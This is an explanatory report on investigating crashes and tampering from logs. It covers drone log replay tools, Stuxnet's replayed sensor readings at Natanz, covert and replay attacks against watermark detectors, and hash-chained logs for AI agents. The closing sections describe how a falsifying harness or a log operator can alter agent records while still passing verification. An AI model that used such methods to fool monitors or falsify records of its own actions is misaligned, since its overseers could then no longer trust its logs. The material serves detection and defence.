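A recorder captures a crash only if the crash triggers it. Under the US rule, a recorder normally has to save data if an airbag deploys or the car's speed changes by about 5 mph within 0.15 seconds. In Tempe, the Volvo's airbags did not deploy, and its speed fell only from 39 to 37 mph in the 0.7 seconds after impact. Its control modules did save some data, but a recorder that met only the minimum requirement might have saved none. A heavy car can kill a pedestrian without slowing enough to trigger a recorder designed around injuries to the car's occupants.

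In Key Largo, 20 seconds of data would have covered about 1,800 feet of road. Investigators could have used it to test Tesla's claim that McGee overrode the speed control, because it would have shown when the recorded accelerator position rose and whether he braked. They would still have needed independent evidence to confirm the pedal reading, as they do when a car accelerates unexpectedly.

The UN requirement would not have applied to McGee's car, because Autopilot was a driver-assistance system and the United States doesn't use UN vehicle regulations. A similar record could have shown whether Autopilot was on and when he overrode it. But with timestamps accurate only to a second, it could not have reliably shown whether he did so before or after an alert that came 1.65 seconds before impact.

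## Re-running drone logs through the control software

Testing Tesla's claim about the accelerator in the Key Largo case requires re-running the car's software with one input changed. Researchers have developed this kind of test mainly for small drones, which are cheap to crash and often run open-source software. They feed a crash log into a program that either traces the error back through the control software or re-runs the flight with one thing changed.

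### Nested controllers

*From Control Model to Program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) explains why a drone's log is hard to read. An autopilot has six controllers, one for movement along each of three axes and one each for roll, pitch and yaw. Each is a chain of smaller controllers. When the drone has to fly east, a position controller compares its position with the target and calculates a target speed. A speed controller compares that with the actual speed and calculates a target acceleration. A drone accelerates sideways by tilting, so the target acceleration sets the targets for the roll and pitch controllers, which drive the motors.

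An error in one controller gives every controller below it in the chain a bad target. The error also affects the position controller at the top, because that controller starts its next cycle from wherever the drone has moved. By the time the drone hits the ground, almost every graph in the log may look abnormal.

The autopilot's warnings can also mislead people about the cause of a problem. *RESAM* (Al Islam, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot who asked for help on the ArduPilot forum after getting warnings about GPS precision, altitude and the gyroscope. Experts on the forum diagnosed a power supply problem, though none of the warnings were about power.

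Al Islam and colleagues also counted the faults that users had diagnosed from logs on the forums for ArduPilot and PX4, another open-source autopilot. Mechanical failure (43 cases) and excessive vibration (41) were the most common. An expert can often recognise these from the recorded movement. A bug in the control program is harder to find, because an ordinary log stores the controllers' targets and measurements but not which parts of the program ran.

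### Tracing a crash to the code

Kim and colleagues built a system called MAYDAY to find bugs in the way a program implements its controllers, such as a missing limit on a setting. It works in six steps:

1. Before the flight, MAYDAY analyses the autopilot's source code to find which parts carry each value from one controller to the next. It adds logging to those parts, which make up about 40% of ArduPilot's "basic blocks", short stretches of code that run from start to finish without branching.
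2. During the flight, the drone logs each controller's target and state (the measured value) along with the path taken through the code. Every entry includes the number of the control cycle, so the two kinds of record line up.
3. After a crash, MAYDAY works backwards from the end of the log. For each controller, it finds when the state stopped following the target, or the target stopped following the mission, and never recovered. The controller with the earliest such moment went wrong first.
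4. It works out which of that controller's inputs was at fault, using the rules in the table below.
5. It traces that input back through the recorded code paths, over as many cycles as necessary, and lists the basic blocks involved.
6. A person reads those blocks to find the bug.

| What separated in the first faulty controller | Do its measurements agree with the next controller's? | Where the error began |
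|---|---|---|
| State and target | No | In the processing of a sensor reading |
| State and target | Yes | In a changed setting, or in the code that calculates the next target |
| Target and mission | Yes | In a mission command, or in the code that handles it |

The middle column is a check on the sensors. If a drone's measured speed doesn't match the speed obtained by adding up its measured accelerations, something corrupted the speed value on its way into the controller.

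In one test accident, a drone picked up a package and flew north at 5 m/s. To compensate for the extra weight, the operator raised a gain, a number that sets how strongly the speed controller reacts to an error. The drone flew normally until a scheduled 90-degree turn, when it became unstable and crashed.

In the log, the speed controllers went wrong first, at cycle 23,267. The drone's acceleration still followed the program's target, which is evidence against a failed motor or propeller. The speed readings agreed with the accelerations, so a corrupted speed value was also unlikely. The remaining explanation was the setting, which MAYDAY traced to the operator's command at cycle 13,938, about 23 seconds earlier at the program's default rate of 400 cycles a second.

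The analysis listed 34 basic blocks, or 89 lines of code. In that code, Kim and colleagues found that the program accepted any gain without checking whether it was in a safe range. The bad gain had almost no effect on the straight leg because the controller multiplies it by the speed error, which is close to zero at a steady speed. The crash was unintended, even though the operator meant to change the setting and the program did what its code specified.

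In another of the accidents, an operator slowed a drone to 15 cm/s to film a site, and afterwards it did not respond to any command to speed up. From the ground this would look like a lost radio link. The usual first test for a mechanical fault, comparing desired and actual movement, would have found nothing, because the drone's speed matched its target exactly. However, the target no longer matched the operator's commands. A line of code meant to enforce a minimum of 20 cm/s checked the drone's existing speed setting instead of the requested one, so it accepted the command for 15 cm/s and rejected every command after that.

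Kim and colleagues tested MAYDAY on ten accidents, each based on a real ArduPilot bug. For safety, they staged the accidents in a simulator, which runs the real control program with a simulated drone and simulated weather. In all ten cases, the code that MAYDAY listed contained the bug, and the lists were 22 to 137 lines long. A simpler method that used only the source code and the ordinary log left more than 4,000 basic blocks to inspect in each case, while MAYDAY left at most 50.

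On a real four-rotor drone, MAYDAY logged up to 1.3 GB in 30 minutes, about 48 times as much as ArduPilot's existing log of the controllers. Writing this log took 7.6% of the time available in each cycle, and the autopilot still met its deadlines.

Kim and colleagues tested MAYDAY only on accidents caused by control bugs, so its perfect score doesn't show what it would report after a propeller broke. They describe MAYDAY as one of several tools an investigator would need, with others covering physical failures and false sensor signals.

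### Repeating the flight with one change

MAYDAY narrows down the possible causes but doesn't test whether the drone would have survived without the suspected one. *RVPLAYER* (Choi, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) rebuilds the flight in a simulator to run this test.

The RVPLAYER system needs a mathematical model of the particular drone, which it fits to data from normal flights. During a flight, it logs commands, changes to settings and an estimate of the wind's effect. In the re-run, the real control program flies a simulated drone. The simulator applies each logged command at its original time and reproduces the logged wind effect. An investigator can then remove a command, remove the wind or change a line of code, and see whether the drone still crashes.

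The main example is a delivery drone. An attacker sends a command that raises the gain on the drone's horizontal speed controller from 0.6 to 5.7. The drone makes deliveries for several days, flying straight routes with gentle turns, and receives various legitimate commands. Then it makes a sharp turn in a strong gust and crashes. If the controller's other terms and limits are left out, a speed error of 2 m/s makes it command an acceleration of 1.2 m/s² with the old gain and 11.4 m/s² with the new one, which is more than the acceleration of gravity.

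The candidate causes are the gust, the change of gain, one of the other changes to settings, and a false sensor reading. Four re-runs test them:

| Change made in the re-run | Result | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| None | Crash | A false sensor reading, because the logged data are enough to reproduce the real crash |
| Remove an unrelated change of setting | Crash | That change as a necessary cause |
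| Remove the gust | No crash | The new gain as a sufficient cause by itself |
| Remove the change of gain | No crash | The gust as a sufficient cause by itself |

The crash required both the gust and the new gain, since removing either one in the re-runs prevents it. The re-runs therefore don't support Choi and colleagues' ranking of the gain as the root cause and the wind as its trigger. That ranking rests on a judgement that a delivery drone should be able to turn in a gust, and that nobody had a good reason to set the gain so high. The re-runs also can't show who sent the command or why, since an operator's typing error would have produced the same flight.

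When Choi and colleagues applied MAYDAY to this crash, it picked out the position controller, although the altered gain belonged to the speed controller. All the controllers had gone wrong within 0.1 seconds of the turn, too close together for MAYDAY to identify which did so first.

They also staged a similar crash with a real drone, a 3DR Solo. After eight changes to its settings, including a higher roll gain, the drone made a 90-degree turn in front of a machine blowing air at 50 mph and crashed. RVPLAYER correctly identified the higher roll gain as the cause. With the original gain restored, the drone made the same turn in the same wind without crashing. This flight test is better evidence than a simulation alone.

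An investigator often has too many changes to try removing every combination of them, since ten changes of setting give 1,024 combinations. RVPLAYER searches the combinations with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most promising ones, mixes and alters them, and tries again. It looks for the smallest set of changes that prevents the accident but leaves the earlier part of the flight as it was. In 18 test cases, the search took 74 to 178 re-runs and lasted from 33 minutes to 2 hours 21 minutes. It found the responsible settings in 12 cases and correctly attributed the other six to outside disturbances.

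Choi and colleagues tested RVPLAYER on four real and two simulated vehicles, including wheeled rovers, and on recordings from five drives by sensor-equipped cars. They report that it found the cause of all 1,194 attacks without a false alarm. However, only 48 of those attacks were on drones and rovers. The other 1,146 were false GPS signals that they added to the car recordings, and 145 of these did not push the car far enough off course to count as an accident. To diagnose the other GPS attacks, RVPLAYER only had to compare the GPS and laser-scanner positions with where the car ended up.

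A smaller comparison shows more about false alarms because it included ten accidents caused by natural disturbances. RVPLAYER identified the cause in all 68 attacks and did not report an attack in any of the ten natural accidents. MAYDAY could analyse only the 12 attacks on settings, and it located the right code in six and the wrong code in the other six. Choi and colleagues were testing their own tool, RVPLAYER, on accidents that suited it, and they had staged the attacks themselves. An investigator of a real crash can't be sure that the true cause is among the candidates.

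RVPLAYER's log is much smaller than MAYDAY's because it doesn't store the path through the code. Logging everything RVPLAYER needs at the full rate would take about 4 GB a day, but its selective logging cuts this by more than 90% in normal flight.

### Noise and drift

A re-run starts from an incomplete record because a drone's processor gives logging low priority and skips it when other work is urgent. On one real flight with two detailed logging options switched on, 85.6% of log events were missing.

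RVPLAYER deals with this by logging selectively. The model of the drone runs during the flight and predicts its movement. While the predictions are good, the simulator can recreate the movement later, so the drone logs little. The rule is:

logging rate = full rate × (current prediction error ÷ largest normal prediction error)

If the full rate is 400 entries a second, the drone makes 100 entries a second when the error is a quarter of the largest normal error. Once the error exceeds the normal range, the drone logs every cycle. It also records every change of setting and always stores positions, angles and sensor readings twice a second.

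Wind is a larger problem because most drones can't measure it. When Choi and colleagues re-ran the delivery flight without wind, the crash disappeared. They estimate the wind's effect as a residual:

disturbance ≈ measured acceleration − acceleration the model predicts from the motor commands

If the model predicts an acceleration of 1.0 m/s² and the drone measures 1.6 m/s², the log stores the difference of 0.6 m/s² as a disturbance. This difference includes everything the model missed, including errors in the accelerometer and the model. A damaged propeller would also appear as a disturbance, because the drone would accelerate less than its motor commands implied. If investigators assumed the disturbance was wind, removing it from the re-run would prevent the crash, and they could wrongly blame wind for a crash on a calm day.

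Even with the disturbance included, small errors build up and the simulated drone drifts from the real flight, so RVPLAYER regularly moves it back to a logged position. Across the vehicles and missions tested, the average error stayed below 0.73 metres in position and 6.4 degrees in angle. Without the recorded disturbances, the average position error was more than four times as large.

Moving the simulated drone back to its logged positions only makes sense while the re-run follows the original flight. If the investigator removes the command that caused a crash, the simulated drone should fly on. The positions logged after that point then no longer apply, so the rest of the re-run depends on the model alone.

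To test the model's accuracy, Choi and colleagues flew a real drone around a square and changed three settings during the flight. They then repeated the flight with different combinations of the changes left out, five times for each combination. Re-runs of the first recording closely matched these flights. The test used ordinary settings in a light breeze, so it is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy during a violent loss of control, when a small error in the model can grow quickly.

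#### Sensor errors

If the unchanged re-run does not end where the real drone did, Choi and colleagues conclude that a sensor gave false readings. They check the sensors one by one, starting from the crash site, the one position they can verify. The GPS position should match the crash site, and the barometer height should match the GPS height. To check the accelerometers and gyroscopes, they re-run the flight using only those readings and compare the path with the GPS track.

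The last comparison is difficult because errors in measured acceleration cause growing errors in the calculated position. A constant accelerometer error of *b* produces a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. At 0.05 m/s², that is 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. Drift this large could hide an attacker's gradual shift of the GPS reading.

Choi and colleagues therefore look at how the gap between the two paths accelerates, which turns the accumulated drift back into the small error *b*. If the GPS reading suddenly starts to drift at a steady speed, the acceleration of the gap has a spike at that moment:

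height of spike ≈ speed of false drift × readings per second

A false drift of 0.5 m/s produces a spike in calculated acceleration of 5 m/s² at ten readings a second, but only 1 m/s² at two readings a second. Both are much larger than an accelerometer error of 0.05 m/s², but these figures leave out the random jitter in GPS positions, which this method magnifies. In the drone and rover tests, RVPLAYER usually placed the start of the false readings within about a second of the true time, with a worst error of 2.3 seconds.

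Re-running a log can reveal a false sensor reading that the log didn't record. In one test, the researchers altered a real drone's gyroscope signal for half a second, timing the false values to fall between log entries. The drone lurched, and the unchanged re-run produced roll angles that differed from the recorded ones, sometimes in the opposite direction. The GPS data matched the crash site and the barometer data matched the GPS, so the fault had to lie in the unit that contains the gyroscopes and accelerometers.

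### Causes a re-run cannot separate

An investigator can't choose between two possible causes if the flight paths they would produce differ by less than the error in the re-run. In 18 flights over an urban area, Choi and colleagues counted any deviation of more than a metre as an accident. Five flights deviated by more than that, and RVPLAYER correctly identified the loss of GPS signal that the researchers had programmed into them. The largest re-run error in any flight was 0.49 metres, which was small enough for these accidents but too large to confirm a cause that moved the drone by 30 centimetres.

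RVPLAYER can also misreport working sensors when several others give false readings. If both GPS and the motion sensors are wrong, it has no reliable reference for checking the barometer and compass. It reports every sensor it cannot verify as false, so it would report these two as false even if they were working. Its record of no false alarms therefore depends on having enough good sensors in each test. If an attacker controls the autopilot software itself, the whole log may be false, leaving no reliable data for a re-run.

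Testing possible causes one at a time can miss the real ones. If either of two bad settings would crash a drone, removing just one doesn't prevent the crash, so the test would wrongly rule out both. RVPLAYER avoids this by testing combinations, and in two of its cases the smallest set whose removal prevented the crash contained two settings. But sometimes removing either of two different sets of the same size prevents an accident, as with the gain and the gust, and the re-runs then can't show which one is to blame.

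### Re-running a self-driving car

A drone's surroundings can often be reduced to a force, but a car has to respond to other vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, which it recognises using neural networks. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) argue that neither MAYDAY nor RVPLAYER can handle this. Their system, ROCAS, recreates the scene in a driving simulator from the recorded positions of the car and everything around it.

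In the main ROCAS example, an open-source driving program called LAV stops a car in the middle of a roundabout, where another vehicle could rear-end it. ROCAS first changes the surroundings but not the software. When it removes a red truck ahead, the car drives on, so the truck triggered the stop.

ROCAS then compares the messages passed between the program's modules in the runs with and without the truck, and finds the first module whose messages differ. This shortens the search, because a driving program can have many settings; Baidu's Apollo has more than 1,100. Finally, ROCAS restores the truck and changes that module's settings. LAV brakes when a neural network estimates the probability that it should brake at more than 0.1. The truck looked enough like a red light to produce a value of about 0.2. The car drove through when the threshold was raised to 0.5, but a higher speed limit made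 no difference.

Feng and colleagues tested 144 accidents of 12 types and report that ROCAS found the responsible setting in each. But they define the cause of an accident as a triggering object plus a wrong setting, so ROCAS searches for a wrong setting even when the fault is elsewhere. In the roundabout example, one could equally blame the network for confusing a truck with a traffic light. Raising the threshold might also make the car ignore a real red light that the network recognised with a probability of 0.4. ROCAS checks that the new setting leaves the car's path before the accident unchanged, but this check covers only a short stretch of one drive.

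The three systems also share a co-author, Xiangyu Zhang of Purdue University, so their results are not independent confirmation that re-runs work.

### Language models as investigators

All these methods need candidate causes to test. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) use language models to find them before anything crashes. One AI agent reads selected parts of an autopilot's code and proposes a flaw, a second writes a test and runs it in a simulator, and a third checks whether the log shows the predicted behaviour. People then confirmed 105 previously unknown flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot.

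One of the PX4 flaws appears when an operator changes the height of the drone's home position in flight. The drone keeps flying to the old target height, but the code that checks whether it has arrived uses the new one. The drone can therefore circle indefinitely without registering its arrival. An investigator who knew about this flaw would look in the log for a change of home position shortly before the circling began.

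GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three attempts when Liang and colleagues gave it only the relevant pieces of code. When given the complete source files, all four models tested missed the flaw and reported simpler bugs instead. The simulator tests are meant to weed out such wrong guesses. The figure of 105 includes only results that passed the human check, so it doesn't measure the system's accuracy.

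In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) diagnose faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks without a re-run. They use the truck's recording, the source code and a short report from the person who noticed the problem. The report can mislead because the time it gives may be several minutes after the fault began, and because it may include the writer's own theory of the cause.

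The system first searches the recording for the last moment of normal operation and the first error. Ordinary software picks out unusual signals between those two points, and a language model condenses them into a timeline. Several AI agents then look for causes separately, each with a different method. For example, one builds a tree of everything that could have led to the symptom, while another traces messages through the code. Only one agent is given the writer's theory, and it has to look for evidence for and against the theory. The system ranks a cause higher if several agents find it.

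The full system included the faulty file in its top three suggestions for 10 of 12 past incidents for which the engineers already knew the fix. A single agent with the same model and tools found it in 8, a difference that could easily be chance. The median cost per incident was $8.69 for the full system and $0.94 for the single agent.

Keeping the writer's theory separate had mixed results. In one incident, the theory was misleading and the single agent followed it. In another, the theory was on the right track, and only the agent that had seen it gave a fully correct explanation.

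Agreement between the agents is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all use the timeline, and an error or omission in it could lead them to the same wrong answer. More than one agent contributed to the best accepted explanation in eight of the nine incidents where an expert accepted one.

Finding the right file is also easier than explaining the failure. Two human experts compared the system's top three explanations with the known fix. One accepted at least one explanation in nine of the 12 incidents, the other in four. In three incidents, the system had pointed to the right code, but neither expert accepted its explanations. Seegers and colleagues also asked two language models to judge the explanations, but this did not settle the disagreement. The experts agreed more about the timelines. Both said the timelines had narrowed the search to at least the right area in eight incidents,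 including two where they had rejected every explanation.

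## Falsified sensor readings at the Natanz centrifuges

Investigators who re-run a drone's log can check its GPS readings against the crash site, but operators of an industrial plant may have nothing similar to check their screens against. Stuxnet, a malicious program that came to light in 2010, exploited this at Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. It was designed to damage centrifuges while the operators saw normal readings.

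### What the operators saw

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a fast rotor. Natanz connected its IR-1 centrifuges, an old model that broke often, in groups of 164 called cascades. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how Iranian engineers worked around the breakages. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off and the rest of the cascade kept running. If several cut-offs raised the gas pressure, exhaust valves released some of the gas.

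An early version of Stuxnet attacked this protection system. It recorded the sensor signals for 21 seconds, then played them back in a loop to the plant's normal control program and the control-room screens. Meanwhile, it closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave. The normal program kept running, but it was responding to old readings and its commands had no effect. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues judged in *Stuxnet 0.5* that closing these valves would have seriously damaged the centrifuges.

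In 2009 the attackers switched to changing the rotors' speed. This version suspended the normal program, which then stopped updating the speed values in the controller's memory. Any screen that read from there would have kept showing the last normal speed. A frozen number would not have looked odd, because the rotors normally run at a constant speed. Langner found that this version, unlike the earlier one, did not replay recorded readings, although many accounts say it did.

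| | Pressure attack | Speed attack |
|---|---|---|
| What screens would have shown | Normal pressures from a 21-second recording | The last normal speed, 63,000 rpm |
| What the centrifuges were doing | Filling with gas at rising pressure | Running at up to 84,600 rpm for 15 minutes or, about a month later, slowing to 120 rpm and speeding up again |
| Why the readings were false | Stuxnet replaced them with old ones | The program that updated them had stopped |

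Evidence from outside the controllers could have exposed the speed attack. Staff in the hall could have heard a whole cascade slow almost to a stop if they had taken off their ear protection. Langner also found that an infected monitoring computer would query the controllers every five seconds for data that Stuxnet had placed there. These queries would have stood out in a recording of network traffic.

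An analyst with a full-precision log could have detected the replayed pressures by searching for exact repeats. Real readings contain random noise, so two 21-second stretches should never match digit for digit. An attacker can avoid such repeats by making a recording as long as the attack.

### Why the damage looked ordinary

Centrifuges at Natanz were already breaking, so operators had little reason to be suspicious when another one failed. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, by the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), cites officials who put the failure rate at up to 10% a year. The control-room screens marked each cut-off centrifuge with a grey dot, and an official photograph from 2008 shows two such dots.

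Langner argues that the attackers took care to keep the sabotage hidden. The pressure attack monitored the centrifuges and stopped before it destroyed large numbers at once, because Iranian engineers would have investigated such a loss and probably explained it. The attack put extra stress on the rotors, so they might break days or weeks later, when every sensor reading was genuine. An engineer who checked the log for the time of a breakage would then have found nothing wrong.

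The number of breakages might have been more informative than any single breakage. ISIS reports that a major problem directly affected at least 11 cascades between November 2009 and late January 2010. At a failure rate of 10% a year, about 45 of the 1,804 centrifuges in 11 cascades would break in three months. A loss of several hundred would be hard to attribute to normal wear, but a bad batch of rotors, as well as sabotage, could cause a cluster of failures.

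The public evidence doesn't show how much damage Stuxnet did at Natanz. Nobody has published how many controllers it infected, and Langner warns that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had a completely different cause. The evidence of what the attackers intended is much stronger. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, concluded from the code that Stuxnet was meant to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from the operators. In most of the crashes described earlier, by contrast, investigators knew what the machine had done and had to work out why.

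### The residual test

Many control systems check their sensors automatically. A model of the plant predicts the next reading from earlier readings and commands, and the computer calculates:

r = measured reading − predicted reading

alarm if r² ÷ S > threshold

Here r is the residual and S is its variance, a measure of spread, in normal operation. Suppose the model predicts a pressure of 50 and S is 4. A reading of 53 gives 3² ÷ 4 = 2.25, and a reading of 58 gives 8² ÷ 4 = 16. If the noise follows a bell curve, the value for a healthy sensor exceeds 6.6 about once in 100 readings and 10.8 about once in 1,000. A threshold of 10.8 would flag only the second reading. Engineers often add these values over a window of readings, which makes small but lasting errors easier to detect. They call this a chi-squared test.

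The test works well against a sensor that jumps or drifts, but it can miss replayed readings because they come from the same plant in the same steady state, with the same noise. *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* compares the attack to intruders playing an old security video while they work. An attacker doesn't need to understand the plant to replay its readings.

Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, show that a replay goes undetected if the controller's predictions converge to those it made during the recording. The controller treats the old readings as current and updates its predictions from them. These predictions differ from the earlier ones at first, but in many systems the difference shrinks at every step. If 60% of it remains each time, a difference of 10 units falls to 0.06 after ten steps. From then on, the residuals (the differences between readings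 and predictions) are almost the same as when the readings were new, so the test raises alarms no more often than in normal operation.

In other systems the difference grows. If it grows by 20% a step, a difference of 0.1 becomes about 24 after 30 steps, and the test will catch the replay. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) calls the test "completely useless" in systems where the difference shrinks. That paper and the survey by Liu and colleagues both recommend changing what the controller sends out.

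### Adding a random signal to the commands

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal to each command and checking whether the readings respond to it. A recording can't respond to the values just sent, because it contains only the effects of older ones. Mo and Sinopoli called the added signal an authentication signal, and engineers now usually call it a physical watermark.

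Suppose the signal has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and each unit of it moves the reading by 0.5 (the gain). The sensor noise also has a variance of 1. After subtracting everything else the model predicts, the reading is:

reading = 0.5 × signal + noise

The test multiplies each signal value by the reading that follows it, then averages the products. A signal of +2 raises the reading by 1 on average, giving a product of 2. A signal of −1 lowers it by 0.5, giving a product of 0.5. Noise scatters the individual products, but their long-run average is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

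A replayed reading is unrelated to the current signal, so the product of the two is as likely to be negative as positive and averages 0. If the attacker recorded the readings while the signal was running, they have a variance of 0.5² × 1 + 1 = 1.25. After 100 samples, the standard error, the typical distance of the calculated average from its true value, is √(1.25 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.11. An average near 0.5 would be more than four standard errors from the 0 expected from a replay.

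If the operator treats any average below 0.25 as a sign of replay, the approximate error rates are:

| Readings | Standard error for replayed data | Replays that pass | Genuine data flagged as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 24% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 1.3% | 2% |
| 400 | 0.06 | Less than 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

The random signal also makes the residual test useful again, because the model now predicts a response to the current signal, while the replayed reading contains a response to an old one. In this example, the average of r² ÷ S rises from 1 to 1.5.

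An investigator can run the same test after an event if the log contains both the random values and the readings, and if the clocks that timestamped them agree closely. If each random value is independent of the last, pairing every reading with the wrong value makes the average product 0, so genuine data will look like a replay. Repeating the calculation with different time shifts would expose this mistake.

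#### Telling a fault from an attack

*A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) suggests running both tests together. During a fault at a sensor's output, the residual test raised an alarm but the random-signal test did not, because the readings still responded to the signal. An alarm from the residual test alone therefore points to a fault. If the random-signal test raises an alarm, the readings have stopped responding to the signal, which a replay would cause.

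An alarm from the random-signal test doesn't prove that anyone intended to deceive the operators, because a sensor that is stuck at one value or has a cut cable would also stop responding to the signal. Checking the readings for noise as well helps narrow down the cause, since a stuck sensor usually produces no noise, while replayed readings contain a normal amount.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a reading is accurate either. If a sensor reads 21 degrees too high, as the replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft did, its readings still rise and fall with the signal, and the constant error averages out of the products.

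#### The cost to control

The random signal makes the plant run slightly worse all the time. Control engineers measure performance with a number that combines deviations from the target with the effort spent correcting them. Liu and colleagues show that the signal raises this number in proportion to the signal's variance. In the example above, cutting the variance to a quarter would cut the increase to a quarter, but the test would need about 340 readings to separate the two cases as clearly as it did with 100.

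The 2017 paper on combining the tests compared signals that raised the control cost by 15%, 45% and 95%. Even 15% may be too much for a plant that has to hold a pressure or temperature precisely. In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) worked out how to maximise detection for a given loss of performance and checked their results in simulations.

Other designs reduce the loss of performance by sending the signal only at intervals, but this gives an attacker some time between tests. Another scheme, described by Liu and colleagues, encodes each sensor's output instead of changing the commands, and a matching decoder recovers the reading. This doesn't reduce performance in normal operation, but it can't protect against someone who falsifies the measurement before it reaches the encoder.

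### What an attacker can still hide

The random-signal test depends on the attacker not knowing the current random value. *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (2018) points out that even if the attacker knows the signal's statistics, the controller can still detect false readings that are independent of the values it actually sent.

An attacker who can read the commands and has an accurate model of the plant can simulate readings instead of replaying recorded ones, by calculating how an undisturbed plant would respond to each random value and adding realistic noise. Stuxnet's pressure attack sat between the control program and the plant's signals, so it could have read the commands. A random signal should have exposed its 21-second loop, provided that the alarm could reach the operators by a route Stuxnet didn't control, but it would not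 have exposed a version that simulated the response. During the speed attack, a test inside the control program would not have run at all, because the program was suspended.

An attacker may not need to see the random values. Suppose the attacker adds 10 units to the command in the example. With a gain of 0.5, the true reading rises by 5, and the attacker subtracts 5 from the reported value before the controller receives it. The reported reading still contains the plant's real noise and response to the random signal, so both tests give normal results while the plant is 5 units from where it should be. Researchers call this a covert attack.

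To hide an added command completely, an attacker needs an exact model of the system and control of every sensor the command affects. Suppose a command of 10 shifts a reading by 5, a gain of 0.5. An attacker who thinks the gain is 0.4 will subtract only 4, leaving an error of 1. If r is the difference between the measured and predicted readings, and its normal variance S is 1, this error raises the average of r² ÷ S from 1 to 2. A sensor whose readings the attacker can't falsify would also show the change. At Natanz, the sound in the hall was one signal the attackers did not falsify.

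*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) classifies attackers by what they know about the system, which data they can read and which signals they can change. This is more useful to an investigator than asking whether a log is secure, because each kind of access casts doubt on different records. *False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) analyses an attacker who controls only some of the sensors and must design false readings that get past the failure detector. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues) shows that observation alone can fail to detect an attacker who knows the model and has access to a set of command and sensor channels.

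The defender also needs an accurate model of the plant. Liu and colleagues note that most published designs assume precise knowledge of the plant, which can be expensive to obtain, though one newer method estimates the model while the system runs. If the plant changes and the model isn't updated, the residuals (the differences between measured and predicted readings) may grow without any attack.

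### Hash chains and write-once storage

The random-signal test checks readings as they arrive, but it doesn't stop someone from editing the log afterwards. A hash chain is meant to prevent that. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and it changes if even one character of the data changes. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is calculated from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash.

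This invented log has three entries, with hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00, pressure 5 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:01, pressure 9 | 7c1e | b245 |
| 3 | 14:02, exhaust valve opens | b245 | 19fa |

If someone later changes the pressure in entry 2 from 9 to 5, the entry's hash becomes, say, e803. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, b245, so the chain breaks at that point.

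Someone who controls the whole log can repair the break by recalculating entry 3. The new chain is consistent but ends in a different hash, say 62d0. Only a person who kept the original hash, 19fa, can tell the log has changed. They would also need that hash to tell if someone had deleted entry 3, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves.

Operators can keep the final hash in write-once storage, which prevents data from being changed or deleted for a set period. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, links its log entries with hashes and lets operators copy the latest hash to such storage. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cautions that outsiders still have to trust an operator who also runs the protected log.

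Suppose the true pressure at 14:01 was 9, but a compromised sensor reported 5. The computer would hash the 5, and the chain would pass every check. If the final hash is safe, the hashes show that nobody has changed the entry since it was written, but not that it was true when written. A hash chain on the Natanz control-room log would have preserved the false, replayed pressures.

The idea is older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agent runs, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. It adds that Schneier and Kelsey later used hashing to protect logs on computers that an attacker might take over. Their method protects entries written before the takeover, but the attacker can still write false ones afterwards.

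### Sealed logs of AI agents

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how much protection each layer adds. They generated a log of 10,000 agent actions and tampered with it at ten positions. One layer combines every 100 entries into one fingerprint, and another records those fingerprints on a public blockchain, which the agent's operator can't rewrite.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | Chain and batch fingerprints | Published fingerprints as well |
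|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Write a second version of the history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain did not detect changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. It also couldn't reveal that a complete second version existed, because each version was internally consistent. Recording an action took about 48 millionths of a second, and publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 actions would cost an estimated $2.30. At one action a second, an attacker could still rewrite up to 100 seconds of unpublished activity at any time.

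*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) adds a secret key to the hash calculation, so someone without the key can't repair the chain after changing an entry. It reports detecting all 500 attempts to tamper with ten-entry logs. Both sets of results mainly confirm that the software implements the mathematics correctly, and don't measure protection from someone who holds the key or controls what enters the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder doesn't guarantee that every action reaches it.

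In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the harness, the software that writes the log and passes messages between the model and its tools, is unreliable. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its records in 28 runs. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in the other 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28.

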